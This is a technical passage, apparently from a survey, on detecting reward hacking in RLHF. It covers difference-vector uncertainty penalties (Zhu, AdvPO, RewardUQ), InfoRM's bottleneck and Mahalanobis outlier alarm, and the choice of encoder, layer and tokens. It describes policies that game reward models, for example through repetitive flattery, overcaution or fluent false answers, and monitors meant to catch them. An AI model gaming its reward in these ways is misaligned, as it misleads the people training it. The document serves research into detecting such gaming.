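Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt and two responses, whose embeddings are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1). Without a reference vector v, the penalty on (1, 1) grows without limit as the ridge shrinks. This growth comes from the first coordinate, which is the same for both responses and so cannot affect the choice between them. If v is (1, 0), the square root in the penalty is at most 1. As a rule of thumb, they recommend setting v to the most common embedding in the data.

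With this penalty, the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most a multiple of f times the square root above, evaluated for the best policy. The comparisons therefore only need to cover the direction from the reference to the best policy, not the whole embedding space. In one problem with four possible responses, choosing the policy with the highest estimated reward, without an uncertainty penalty, leaves an average shortfall of at least 0.1 however many comparisons there are, while the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

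A single reference vector is enough for coordinates that never vary, but not for length in the earlier example, which varies between prompts but not within pairs. If v = (2.5, 0.5), the mean of all eight responses, the response (4, 1) scores 4.7 with H, even though it is the chosen response to the fourth prompt. Averaging over prompts before computing the penalty, as Zhu and colleagues do, avoids this problem for a policy as a whole, but a developer who wants to score individual responses needs a reference for each prompt. The response (4, 1) scores 0.49 when measured from (4, 0), the rejected response to the fourth prompt, and 6.3 as an answer to the second prompt, measured from (2, 0).

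The method also works when people rank K responses to each prompt, with Σ averaged over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Four responses give six differences, but these span at most three dimensions, so they cover less of the space than six unrelated pairs could.

### AdvPO's reference responses

AdvPO also includes a reference, in the form of an acceptable response to each prompt, such as the dataset's chosen response or one from the SFT model. The policy maximises its average reward minus the average reward of the reference responses, less the usual KL penalty, under the worst weights φ that satisfy

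√( (φ − φ̂)ᵀ M (φ − φ̂) ) ≤ b.

Let g be the mean embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses. The worst weights are φ̂ − b M⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g), and they lower the policy's lead over the references by b√(gᵀM⁻¹g). This reduction is the penalty of Zhu and colleagues, with the mean reference embedding as v and M in place of the difference matrix. AdvPO therefore scores a difference, but uses a matrix built from single responses. In the length example, suppose the references are the chosen responses and the policy doubles the length of each. Then g is (2.5, 0), and √(gᵀM⁻¹g) is 0.42. Using H instead of M would give 7.9.

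Zhang and colleagues justify the references by showing that they pull the policy towards good responses, provided that the references' true reward is positive on average. That condition is hard to interpret because comparisons do not fix the zero point of the reward. A simpler justification is that whatever the policy's responses share with the references cancels out of g, so the policy is not penalized for it.

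Because AdvPO averages the embeddings before measuring their distance, its penalty is never larger than the average of separate penalties on each response. Zhang and colleagues consider this an advantage, since heavy penalties can stop a policy from improving. The drawback is that opposite changes cancel out in the average. If half of the responses become longer and the other half become shorter by the same amount, g does not change.

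They tested AdvPO with 7-billion-parameter Llama models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues (HH) and on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries. They used 200 test prompts for HH and 100 for TL;DR. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped, and three people decided the cases where its two verdicts differed or it called a tie. The table shows the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the first method named in each row.

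| Comparison | HH: win / tie / loss | TL;DR: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPO against PPO | 31.0 / 49.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without references | 36.5 / 33.0 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |
| AdvPO against PPO with references | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| AdvPO against a separate penalty on each response | 36.0 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| Separate penalty on each response against PPO | 33.5 / 39.5 / 27.0 | 50 / 20 / 30 |

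On TL;DR, the references made a large difference. AdvPO beat the version without references by almost the same margin as it beat ordinary PPO, which suggests that the penalty achieved little there without them. On HH, the gain was 73 wins against 61 losses, which could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference between the datasets to the quality of the references, which was high in TL;DR and uneven in HH.

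Some of the gain on TL;DR may not come from better estimates of uncertainty. When PPO also received reference responses, AdvPO's lead shrank to 55 wins against 39 losses, and two equally good methods would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. In theory, references should not help PPO, because the reward of a fixed reference cancels like a prompt-level penalty, but they may still make training steadier. All the versions of AdvPO used M, so the experiment shows the value of a reference but not whether H would have worked better.

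### What difference vectors miss

A difference vector removes anything unusual that both responses share. Suppose the responses in the example had lengths far outside the dataset's range, at (40, 1) and (40, 0). Their difference is the familiar (0, 1), which scores 0.49. The single-response score of (40, 1) with M is 6.3, so only the single-response score shows that the lengths are unusual.

This would do no harm if the reward were linear in fixed embeddings, because the shared length would cancel out in the comparison. But a network's "quality" coordinate may stop measuring quality on text this unlike its training data. The reward model that LeVine and colleagues tested lost accuracy on translated summaries, even though both responses in each pair were in the same language.

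Differences also require a second response at scoring time. For a fixed set of training prompts, the developer can generate one response to each before optimisation begins and store its embedding. For each new prompt, the developer must generate an extra response and run it through the reward model. Best-of-N selection and GRPO already produce several responses to each prompt, and comparing these with each other takes almost no extra compute. But if all of them have drifted in the same way, the differences between them remain small. An odd reference response causes the opposite problem by making ordinary responses look distant.

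The derivation also covers only the linear head. Zhu and colleagues hold the embedding fixed to keep the analysis simple, though they acknowledge that OpenAI's InstructGPT, their main example, could train it along with the head. If earlier layers give two different texts the same embedding, the difference between the embeddings is zero, and no score based on that difference can separate the texts. Shen and colleagues warn that their method depends on informative last-layer features.

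Differences are still the right unit when other weights are trained too, but they are differences between gradients rather than embeddings. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) approximates the Bradley-Terry model around the current weights θ. Each comparison then contributes ∇r(a) − ∇r(b), where a and b are the two items compared and ∇r is the gradient of the reward with respect to θ. The slope of the logistic function, p(1 − p), again sets the weight of the comparison. For a linear head, the gradient with respect to φ is the embedding, so the difference is again z. A full network has billions of weights, so in practice θ must be restricted to a small subspace.

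### Differences in uncertainty estimates

Some recent methods build their matrix from differences but then apply it to single responses. *RewardUQ* includes a Bayesian linear head of this kind. It omits the weights p(1 − p) from H, which depend on φ and would need recomputing after every update. For each response it computes the interval r ± β√(eᵀH⁻¹e), where β is a scale factor. The largest plausible lead of one response over another is then the top of the first response's interval minus the bottom of the second's.

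This adds the two uncertainties even when they have the same cause. In the length example, (2, 1) and (2, 0) each have an uncertainty of 6.3, almost all of it about the effect of length. Adding these gives an uncertainty of 12.7 for the reward difference, although both responses have the same length and the standard error of the difference is only 0.49. Lowering β shrinks every interval in proportion, so it cannot separate this pair, whose reward difference is well estimated, from one with an uncertain difference.

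The method nevertheless did well in *RewardUQ*, which trained reward models from Qwen 3 language models and Skywork reward models, and evaluated them on RewardBench with a measure that rewards confident correct rankings and penalises confident errors. The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings, although an ensemble of small networks did better after training on UltraFeedback. Both methods worked much better with embeddings from an existing reward model than from a general language model. The tests did not include policy optimisation, so they do not show how the intervals behave as a policy drifts.

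Ensembles have a similar problem. Suppose one member gives two responses rewards of 3 and 1, and another gives them 13 and 11. Their rewards differ by 10 points for each response, but both members put the difference between the responses at 2. *RewardUQ* adds a term to the training loss to keep rewards centred around zero. Measuring the ensemble's disagreement about reward differences would remove the 10-point offset without the extra term.

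Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, also start from differences. Their model lets some annotators be more reliable than others, which changes the weight of each comparison in H. To test whether one response is better than another, they add the variances of the two rewards, reasoning that different language models wrote the responses independently. However, the uncertainty comes from the estimated reward weights, which both rewards share, so the variance of the difference between the rewards should be dᵀH⁻¹d, where d is the difference between the embeddings. Adding the variances makes the interval too wide when the two rewards have positively correlated errors, as they do when the responses share an untested feature.

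This may have affected their comparison of two language models, Zephyr 7B and Dolly v2 7B, on 805 prompts, because intervals that are too wide turn wins and losses into ties. Counting a tie as half a win, Zephyr's win rate was 50.373%, a net lead of only six prompts.

Liu and colleagues also used the lower end of each single-response interval in best-of-N selection, and judged the selected responses with a separate reward model. They compared four selection rules with and without this adjustment, at five values of N from 20 to 128. The adjustment helped in 17 of the 20 comparisons, by at most 3.4%, but the comparisons overlap because they draw on the same set of responses. A natural next test would be a penalty on each response's difference from a stored reference.

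### Differences in choosing pairs to label

Most work on active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the pairs for people to label, uses differences throughout. Zhu and colleagues suggest labeling the pair whose difference vector has the largest score under (Σ + λI)⁻¹. In the example, an algorithm using this rule would choose two responses of different lengths over another pair that differs only in quality.

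*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) describes a method that first picks a promising response and then a rival to compare it with. One of its two rules chooses the rival whose probability of winning is most uncertain. For small errors, the variance of that probability p is about p²(1 − p)² · dᵀH⁻¹d, where d is the difference between the two responses' features, so uncertainty shared by both responses cancels. The other rule favours rivals that are likely to be strong. On a standard two-variable optimisation problem, an equal mix of the two rules needed the fewest comparisons.

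Shen and colleagues choose each batch of pairs to make the determinant of H as large as possible, which is known as D-optimal design. The determinant is small if any direction has little information, so the rule avoids filling the batch with one kind of difference. They compared it with other rules on Anthropic's data, using embeddings from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and gold reward models in place of human labelers. D-optimal selection gave the best and most stable results, with or without counting earlier batches. It also beat a rule that maximises the determinant without the weights p(1 − p), so the weights that *RewardUQ* leaves out for speed seem to matter when choosing pairs. None of the rules maximised the determinant of a single-response matrix such as M, so the experiment does not directly compare differences with single responses.

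Shen and colleagues also let the algorithm pair responses to different prompts, which improved efficiency in most cases. This may be because comparisons within a prompt provide little information about the relative level of rewards on different prompts. In the length example, comparing the chosen response to the first prompt with that to the fourth gives a difference of (−3, 0). Adding this one comparison to H lowers the score of (2, 0) from 6.3 to 0.66. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) also notes that reward models trained on pairs may lack calibration across prompts. However, people may find it hard to compare responses to different prompts, such as a good poem and a good recipe.

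When language models supply the labels, the judge may be biased. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second set of features to describe how the judge deviates from people. If the judge favors long responses and the better response in every pair is also longer, the labels cannot separate quality from the judge's length bias. The method subtracts this ambiguous information from the information matrix before choosing pairs.

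It also gives more weight to errors that would change the policy. The weight on each direction depends on how much the policy's responses to the same prompt vary along it. Minimising the resulting criterion amounts to minimising the average of dᵀI⁻¹d, where I is the adjusted information matrix and d is a response's embedding minus the policy's mean embedding for that prompt. The averaged quantity is a squared difference score that uses the policy's mean embedding as the reference.

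On Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, the method reduced the estimated loss from using the resulting policy by 29.1% compared with a design that ignored the judge's deviations. Both designs used difference vectors, so the gain comes from adjusting for those deviations.

Single-response and difference scores each detect cases the other misses, and a developer can compute both from the same embeddings. With 4,096 coordinates, the matrix for each score takes about 67 megabytes. A difference score suits a penalty on the policy, while a single-response score can flag text that is unfamiliar as a whole. The table shows what each combination detects and misses.

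| Matrix built from | New item scored | Detects | Misses | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single responses | Single response | Text unlike the whole dataset, even if every response to the prompt shares the novelty | Changes that no comparison tested, if responses to other prompts vary in the same way | Separate penalties by Zhang and colleagues |
| Single responses | Difference from a reference | Movement away from the reference in directions rare in the dataset | The same untested changes; novelty shared with the reference | AdvPO |
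| Differences | Single response | Large values along directions that comparisons did not test | Movement towards the origin; whether two responses share the same uncertainty | *RewardUQ*; Liu and colleagues |
| Differences | Difference from a reference or rival | Changes whose effect on preference no comparison tested | Novelty shared by both responses; errors in the learned features | Zhu and colleagues; Cercola and colleagues |

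## Choosing the network: the reward model's own features or another encoder

Any network that turns text into vectors can supply the embedding for a distance score. Developers mostly choose between the reward model itself and a general encoder, which may be the pretrained language model underneath the reward model or an unrelated embedding model. The reward model computes its score from its own features, but training may have given similar features to responses that differ in important ways. A general encoder preserves more of these differences, but its embeddings also change with differences in the text that don't make the score less reliable.

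One hacked response shown by Miao and colleagues answers a question about weird Christmas traditions by listing a few and then wishing the reader well over and over. If no pair in the preference dataset contrasted one friendly closing sentence with ten, nothing in training pushes the embeddings of two such responses apart, and the final layer may represent both as a warm, complete answer. If the embeddings are equal, the rewards and distances computed from them are too, so the hacked response would get a high reward and a small distance. A pretrained language model is more likely to preserve the difference, because repetition matters a great deal for predicting the next word.

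The opposite failure is a false alarm. A policy asked which soil suits a cactus might give a clear, accurate answer, full of Latin names, about an obscure South African succulent. A general encoder could place this answer far from a reference set of everyday conversations. If the reward depends on clarity and not on the species, it is still reliable here, and a distance penalty would only teach the policy to avoid writing about rare plants.

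These failures correspond to different errors in the reward. Distance in the reward model's last layer can reveal poorly known weights φ, but not errors in the embedding. A general encoder might reveal those errors, but it can't show which directions the preference data left undetermined.

### How InfoRM compresses the features

InfoRM, the specially trained reward model of Miao and colleagues, is an attempt to make a reward model's own features better suited to measuring distance. It adds a narrow layer of 128 or 256 coordinates between the language model and the reward. For each response, the language model produces a mean m_j and a standard deviation s_j for every coordinate j. The latent vector c has coordinates

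c_j = m_j + s_j ε_j,

where ε_j is random noise from a standard normal distribution. A small network g then turns c into the reward.

Training aims to maximise

I(C; Y) − α I(X; C | Y),

where X is the text, C the latent vector and Y the preference label. I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term favours latent vectors that predict the label. The second penalises whatever else they reveal about the text, and α sets how strongly. This is an information bottleneck, an older idea from machine learning that Miao and colleagues adapted to preference pairs.

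Neither term has a formula that a computer can evaluate for real text, so training maximises a lower bound instead. For one pair, the bound is

log σ( g(c⁺) − g(c⁻) ) − α [ K(y⁺) + K(y⁻) ].

The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry objective. K is the KL divergence between a response's distribution over latent vectors and a standard normal distribution:

K = ½ Σ_j ( m_j² + s_j² − 1 − log s_j² ).

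A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every response adds no penalty and contains only noise. One with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 adds a penalty of 2.3, or 0.23 in the objective when α is 0.1. Training keeps such a coordinate informative only if it improves the predicted preferences by more than 0.23. The bound penalizes all information about the text, including the part that predicts the label, so strong compression can remove useful features too. In tests on Llama 2 7B, an α of 0.1 worked best.

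Squared distances also vary less in a narrow layer, which makes a given shift easier to detect. If embeddings are Gaussian with k coordinates, the squared Mahalanobis distance of ordinary responses has mean k and standard deviation √(2k). Suppose that hacking adds 30 to a response's squared distance. With 128 coordinates, the standard deviation is 16 and the AUROC would be about 0.88. With 4,096 coordinates, the standard deviation is 91 and the AUROC would be only about 0.59. This comparison assumes that the narrow layer preserves the shift.

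The compression did not make the reward model less accurate. InfoRM did about as well as a standard reward model on held-out pairs from its training datasets, and somewhat better on other data. On RewardBench, InfoRM's accuracy was 68.7% and the standard model's was 64.9% when both started from Llama 2 7B. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 78.5% and 77.3%.

### The penalty and the outlier test

Miao and colleagues call the distance penalty described earlier IBL (information bottleneck latent regularisation). The developer computes the mean and covariance of the SFT responses' latent vectors once, before training, so scoring each new response takes little more computation than multiplying by a 128 × 128 matrix. A penalty strength γ of 0.1 gave the best results.

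The training alarm described earlier is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), the share of responses with a chi-squared p-value below 0.01. With 128 coordinates, and so 128 degrees of freedom, a typical SFT response lies about 11.3 units from the mean, and a response counts toward the MOP if it lies more than 13.0 units away.

That margin is narrow, so the covariance matrix has to be accurate. If a developer estimates it from 500 Gaussian responses, new responses from the same model will have an average squared distance of 173, above the squared threshold of 168. The test would flag about half of them instead of 1%. With 5,000 reference responses, the average falls to 131, close to the ideal 128.

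Miao and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained the reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and ran PPO on equal numbers of prompts from each. GPT-4 labeled which responses were hacked. On fifteen datasets and with all four language models, the hacked responses lay much further from the SFT responses than normal ones did. When the policy trained against a standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply.

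GPT-4 also compared the trained policies with each other. The table shows the percentages of wins, ties and losses for policies that used InfoRM with IBL.

| Opponent | Llama 2, helpful | Llama 2, harmless | Llama 3, helpful | Llama 3, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 59.8 / 29.3 / 10.9 | 65.8 / 27.8 / 6.4 | 41.7 / 38.5 / 19.8 | 72.9 / 21.5 / 5.6 |
| Standard reward model with KL penalty | 66.3 / 24.1 / 9.6 | 42.8 / 41.1 / 16.1 | 71.2 / 21.9 / 6.9 | 42.1 / 39.1 / 18.8 |
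| InfoRM alone | 28.2 / 47.6 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 44.5 / 16.3 | 25.8 / 53.4 / 20.8 | 43.6 / 38.5 / 17.9 |
| InfoRM with KL penalty | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 | 62.4 / 20.8 / 16.8 | 32.0 / 42.0 / 26.0 |

The comparison with InfoRM alone isolates the effect of the distance penalty. The penalty clearly helped on harmlessness prompts, where policies tend to become too cautious, but helped only slightly on helpfulness prompts. The KL penalty did almost as well on harmlessness but held the policy back on helpfulness. InfoRM alone, which uses compression without a distance penalty, lost more often than it won against a standard reward model with a KL penalty on harmlessness prompts, both for Llama 3 (25.1% wins, 27.3% losses) and for Qwen 2.5 (29.7% wins, 37.8% losses).

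The experiments never apply the same Mahalanobis penalty to a standard reward model's features. The win rates therefore support the combination of InfoRM and IBL, but don't show that InfoRM's features are better for measuring distance.

In another experiment, InfoRM acted only as a monitor. The policy trained against a standard reward model, and MOP in InfoRM's latent space determined when to stop training. On Llama 2, this worked better than a KL penalty. A developer who is happy with an existing reward model could train a second, compressed one just to measure distance.

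### Do outliers in a standard reward model mark hacking?

Miao and colleagues found that responses were more scattered in a standard reward model's latent space than in InfoRM's, and that the outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. They conclude that IBL and MOP work only with InfoRM. If they are right, a developer cannot expect the largest Mahalanobis distances in the last layer of an off-the-shelf reward model to indicate hacking.

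The evidence for this is a pair of two-dimensional t-SNE maps, one for each reward model. t-SNE is designed to keep neighbouring points together, but it distorts larger distances and the spread in each direction, so how far a response lies from the middle of the map may not reflect its Mahalanobis distance. A fairer test would compute the Mahalanobis distances in both reward models and compare their AUROCs.

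However, Zhang and colleagues used a standard reward model's last layer and found that their score was related to the reward model's error. The two results are compatible, because a score can be related to error on average even if its most extreme values aren't hacked responses. Together they suggest that a standard reward model's features are noisy but still useful.

The GPT-4 labels also limit the finding, because GPT-4 was prompted to look for repetition, excessive caution and straying from the question. It would therefore label a fluent, relevant but false answer as normal, however much the reward model overrated it, and a repetitive answer as hacked even if its reward was low. Repetition and refusals also change a text's length and vocabulary, which almost any encoder represents. A general encoder might therefore have separated these responses just as well, but the comparison included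 only the two reward models.

MOP also involves two steps that are not part of the chi-squared formula. Miao and colleagues first apply an extra mapping to the latent vectors, which preserves local structure and makes hacked responses stand out more. It isn't clear how much of the separation comes from this mapping and how much from the bottleneck. They then keep only the SFT responses inside a high-probability ellipsoid, so that the reference set is close to Gaussian. Removing the most distant SFT responses shrinks the estimated covariance, which increases the distances computed from it. An honest but unusual response like those removed would now raise an alarm. The threshold of 0.01 no longer guarantees a false-alarm rate of 1%, so a developer should measure that rate on SFT responses not used to fit the test.

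The choice of distance mattered a great deal within InfoRM's latent space. On Llama 2 with AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked responses from normal ones. The two groups overlapped heavily under Euclidean distance, and the cosine distances of all responses were close to zero. This suggests that hacking moved responses in directions where SFT responses hardly vary. The comparison covers one model and one dataset and relies on plots instead of error rates.

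Miao and colleagues also justify IBL theoretically, arguing that it matches the pessimistic objective of Zhu and colleagues. The proof requires the difference matrix, Σ z zᵀ, to be about twice the covariance of the SFT responses. That would be true if the two responses in a pair were drawn independently from the whole distribution, but they answer the same prompt and so have much in common. As in the earlier length example, the SFT covariance could then make untested changes look safe. The bottleneck may reduce this problem by discarding topics and other shared features that don't help predict preferences.

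### What fine-tuning keeps and discards

Research on text classifiers offers more direct evidence about the loss of distinctions. Until 2023, researchers usually fine-tuned a language model on the familiar data before using it to detect unfamiliar text. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) compared RoBERTa, an early and small language model, with and without this fine-tuning. The table shows the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance for three of the paper's tests, with ordinary classifier training as the fine-tuning method.

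| Familiar data | New data | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a logic test | 1.000 | 0.945 |
| Long film reviews | Short film reviews | 0.996 | 0.893 |
| News on some topics | News on other topics | 0.550 | 0.877 |

The pretrained model was almost perfect when the new text came from a different source, but barely better than chance when only the topics were new. The nearest-neighbour distance helped there, with an AUROC of 0.816, but fine-tuning did better, with 0.925.

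Uppaal and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the embedding space. A pretrained model places each source of text in its own compact cluster. Fine-tuning splits the cluster of text it trains on into one cluster per class, and text from other sources ends up in the gaps between them. Detection gets worse with longer fine-tuning. In one setting, AUROC on the sentence pairs fell from 95.5% after one epoch to 91.9% after ten.

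Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, found the same trade-off on eight benchmarks and looked for its cause. While fine-tuning RoBERTa to classify the sentiment of short film reviews, they repeatedly tested whether a simple classifier could still tell from the embedding how long a sentence was and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Both became harder to recover as training went on, and long film reviews became harder to detect. The long reviews average 230 tokens and the short ones 19, so length alone would almost be enough to tell them apart. But length is of little use for classifying sentiment, and fine-tuning had partly erased it from the embedding.

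A second experiment supports the causal explanation, which the correlation alone doesn't prove. Chen and colleagues recovered part of the lost detection ability by fine-tuning in ways designed to preserve the pretrained features. At the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of familiar text, the best of these methods reduced the share of new-source texts that went undetected from 81.0% to 60.3%. The pretrained model without fine-tuning missed 29.9%.

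Their remedy, GNOME, uses both networks. It computes a Mahalanobis distance in each, standardises them on held-out familiar text, and takes the average:

G = ½ [ (D_pre − m_pre) / s_pre + (D_ft − m_ft) / s_ft ].

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of each distance on the held-out text. Without this step, the network with the larger distances would dominate. The table gives the percentage of new texts that each method missed.

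| Features | New source or style | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 29.9 | 70.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.0 | 33.9 |
| Two fine-tuned models | 81.4 | 30.8 |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned (GNOME) | 36.9 | 36.1 |

Adding a second fine-tuned model helped very little, so GNOME's gain comes from the difference between the two kinds of features, not from the extra computation.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to reward models. Reward-model training discards whatever fails to predict preferences, which may differ from what a sentiment classifier discards. For example, people often prefer longer answers, so length helps predict preferences and training may preserve it. Both studies also measured distance to the nearest class mean, and preference data have no classes. Finally, Miao and colleagues trained their reward models for one epoch at a low learning rate, which probably leaves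 more of the pretrained features intact than ten epochs would.

Policy drift can resemble either kind of shift. A policy that becomes wordy, repetitive or evasive has changed its style, and the classifier studies suggest that pretrained features would detect this better. A policy that learns to give wrong answers in a familiar style produces text that a pretrained encoder may place among the honest answers. The fine-tuned features are more likely to detect this change, provided that the reward model learned to represent the relevant difference from the preference data.

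### Larger encoders

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) strengthens the case for pretrained features. The researchers tested 59 combinations of frozen networks and detection tasks in vision and language. They used no class labels, so their Mahalanobis distance has a single mean and covariance, like the one a developer would fit to preference data. They compared it with a more elaborate detector, a small diffusion model that learns the local shape of the data. With older encoders such as BERT, which detector did better depended on the dataset. Both improved between the 0.6-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3, and the gap between them almost vanished.

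With a strong encoder, the simple formula may be good enough. But a larger encoder isn't necessarily a stronger one. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the pretrained features of the larger RoBERTa missed 71.2% of unfamiliar texts on average, compared with 50.3% for the smaller one. Barkley and colleagues also didn't test a fine-tuned Qwen for comparison, and their language tasks used new user intents and text from other sources, not text from a policy being optimised.

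Detecting text from a language model that did not contribute to the training data is a closer parallel to policy drift. In *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026), a simple classifier on frozen features, fitted to about 25 labeled examples per class, scored 0.893 on such text, while a fully fine-tuned detector with about 30,000 training samples scored 0.831. Most of the signal that carried over to new generators was already present in the pretrained model, as a measure of how typical a text is under that model. When the human and AI texts were matched for typicality, detection fell from 0.85 to 0.58. What fine-tuning added worked well on familiar generators but poorly on new ones.

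The SFT model is a possible compromise. Its training adapts it to the kind of response the developer wants, without teaching it to reduce each response to one number. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes experiments in which pretrained LLaMA models already detected unfamiliar text well, and fine-tuning on familiar data could improve their detection. Fine-tuning the model to generate text, as SFT does, generalised better than training it as a classifier, probably because generation is closer to the original pretraining task.

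### Novelty in preference learning

Some work on collecting preference labels already measures novelty outside the reward model. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) introduces BAL-PM, a method for choosing the most informative pairs for people to label. BAL-PM first uses an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model to find pairs on which the networks' predictions disagree. Used alone, this rule kept selecting near-duplicates, and only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct.

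BAL-PM therefore adds a bonus for unfamiliar prompts, measured in the last layer of the same frozen model. It selects the pair with the highest value of

U(x, y₁, y₂) + b · [ log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1) / k ],

where U is the ensemble's disagreement and b sets the size of the bonus. D(x) is twice the distance from the prompt to one of its nearest neighbours among all available prompts, so it is large in sparsely populated regions. The count n(x) is the number of already selected prompts within half that distance, k is the number of coordinates, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows slowly, much like a logarithm. Each selection lowers the bonus for nearby prompts.

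Compared with random selection, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels to reach the same quality on summaries of Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on summaries of news articles, which were not in its training data. The reduction on Reddit was about the same with frozen models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. Freezing the model also lets the developer compute the embeddings only once and keeps the distances comparable as labels come in.

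The bonus depends only on the prompt, so it is suitable for choosing what to label but would cancel out as a penalty on the policy. The method also illustrates the weakness of a general encoder, since Melo and colleagues warn that nonsensical prompts may be scattered across the embedding space. The method would then rate them as highly novel and waste labels on them.

Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, used a reward model's own features instead of another encoder's. They froze Starling-RM-7B and added a second linear layer that estimates the probability that an input is unfamiliar. They trained this layer on ordinary chat data and on artificial outliers written by Llama 3 70B. This leaves the rewards unchanged, and the new layer can put most of its weight on the few feature directions that distinguish outliers instead of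 spreading it across all directions.

However, such a detector learns only the kinds of outlier it has seen. In related experiments on harm detection by Abbas and colleagues, a larger model trained end to end missed no mathematics problems but missed 56% and 66% of the examples in two tests with other categories of harm. An added layer of this sort can still help a developer choose a network. If it can separate honest from hacked responses using the pretrained model's features but not the reward model's, training has probably merged them.

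No published study appears to compare features from a reward model, its pretrained or SFT base, and an unrelated encoder on the same reward model and drifting policy. The closest evidence covers one comparison at a time: InfoRM against a standard reward model, pretrained against fine-tuned classifiers, and reward-model features against random features, which did worse in experiments by Yu and colleagues.

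Until someone runs that comparison, the safest choice is to compute distances in both the reward model and the SFT model. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty already runs every response through the SFT model to get its probabilities, so the second embedding takes little extra computation. For an alarm, the developer can standardise both distances as in GNOME but keep them separate, since an average can hide a response that is extreme in only one. For a penalty, the reward model's features are the better starting point, because distances from a general encoder would also penalise harmless novelty. If the SFT distance keeps rising while the reward model's distance stays flat, the developer should read some of the responses, since the change may be harmless or may be one that the reward model's features don't distinguish.

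## Choosing the layer and the tokens

A language model computes one vector for every token at every layer. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a library for studying the internals of reward models, examines a reward model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per vector. That model produces 32,000 vectors for a prompt of 900 tokens and a response of 100. The linear head uses only the last token's vector in the last layer. A distance score can use that vector, a different one, or an average of many, and the choice affects which changes the score detects.

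### What each token's vector can reflect

Models such as Llama and Qwen are decoder-only, so each token's vector can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The prompt comes first, so its tokens have the same vectors whatever the response. A distance computed from them is therefore a prompt-level score and cancels in policy training. The vectors of the response's tokens also depend on the prompt, so a "response embedding" built from them changes when the same response follows a different prompt. In encoder models such as DeBERTa, which LeVine and colleagues tested, each token's vector can depend on all the others, so even the prompt's vectors can change with the response.

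The last token has an advantage in a reward model. The reward is a weighted sum of the entries in that token's last-layer vector, so any edit that changes the reward must also change the vector. The other tokens affect the reward only through lower layers, from which the last token gathers information. Averaging the last layer over the response therefore mostly averages vectors that don't affect the reward. In an SFT model, these vectors are used to predict the next token, so their average has a clearer meaning.

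The choice of token also limits the choice of layer. In the first few layers, the last token's vector contains little information about the rest of the response and mostly reflects the marker that ends it. A last-token score therefore needs a late layer, while a mean over the response can work at any depth. Last-token scores are also sensitive to truncation, because when a length limit cuts a response off, the last token is an ordinary word instead of the end marker, and the distance may be large for that reason alone.

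### How averaging dilutes a change

Suppose the prompt has L tokens with mean vector m_P, and the response has T tokens with mean vector m_R. The mean over all the tokens is

(1 − w) m_P + w m_R, where w = T / (L + T).

With 900 prompt tokens and 100 response tokens, w is 0.1, so any shift in the response mean is ten times smaller in the overall mean. The Mahalanobis distance would correct for this if all the variation shrank equally, but the variation between prompts hardly shrinks. Suppose prompt means and response means vary independently along some direction, each with a standard deviation of 1, and optimisation moves the response mean by 3. The response mean is then 3 standard deviations from its usual value, but the overall mean, which has a standard deviation of 0.91, moves by 0.3, or only 0.33 standard deviations.

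Difference vectors avoid most of this problem. Two equally long responses to the same prompt share the term (1 − w) m_P, so subtracting one embedding from the other cancels it. If their lengths differ, some of the prompt's mean remains. Lengthening a response from 100 to 200 tokens raises w from 0.10 to 0.18, which moves the overall mean even when m_P and m_R stay the same.

A mean over the response alone can still hide a short unusual passage. If ten tokens in a 500-token response each lie 5 units from their usual positions, the mean moves by only 0.1. A false claim or a sentence of flattery can be this short.

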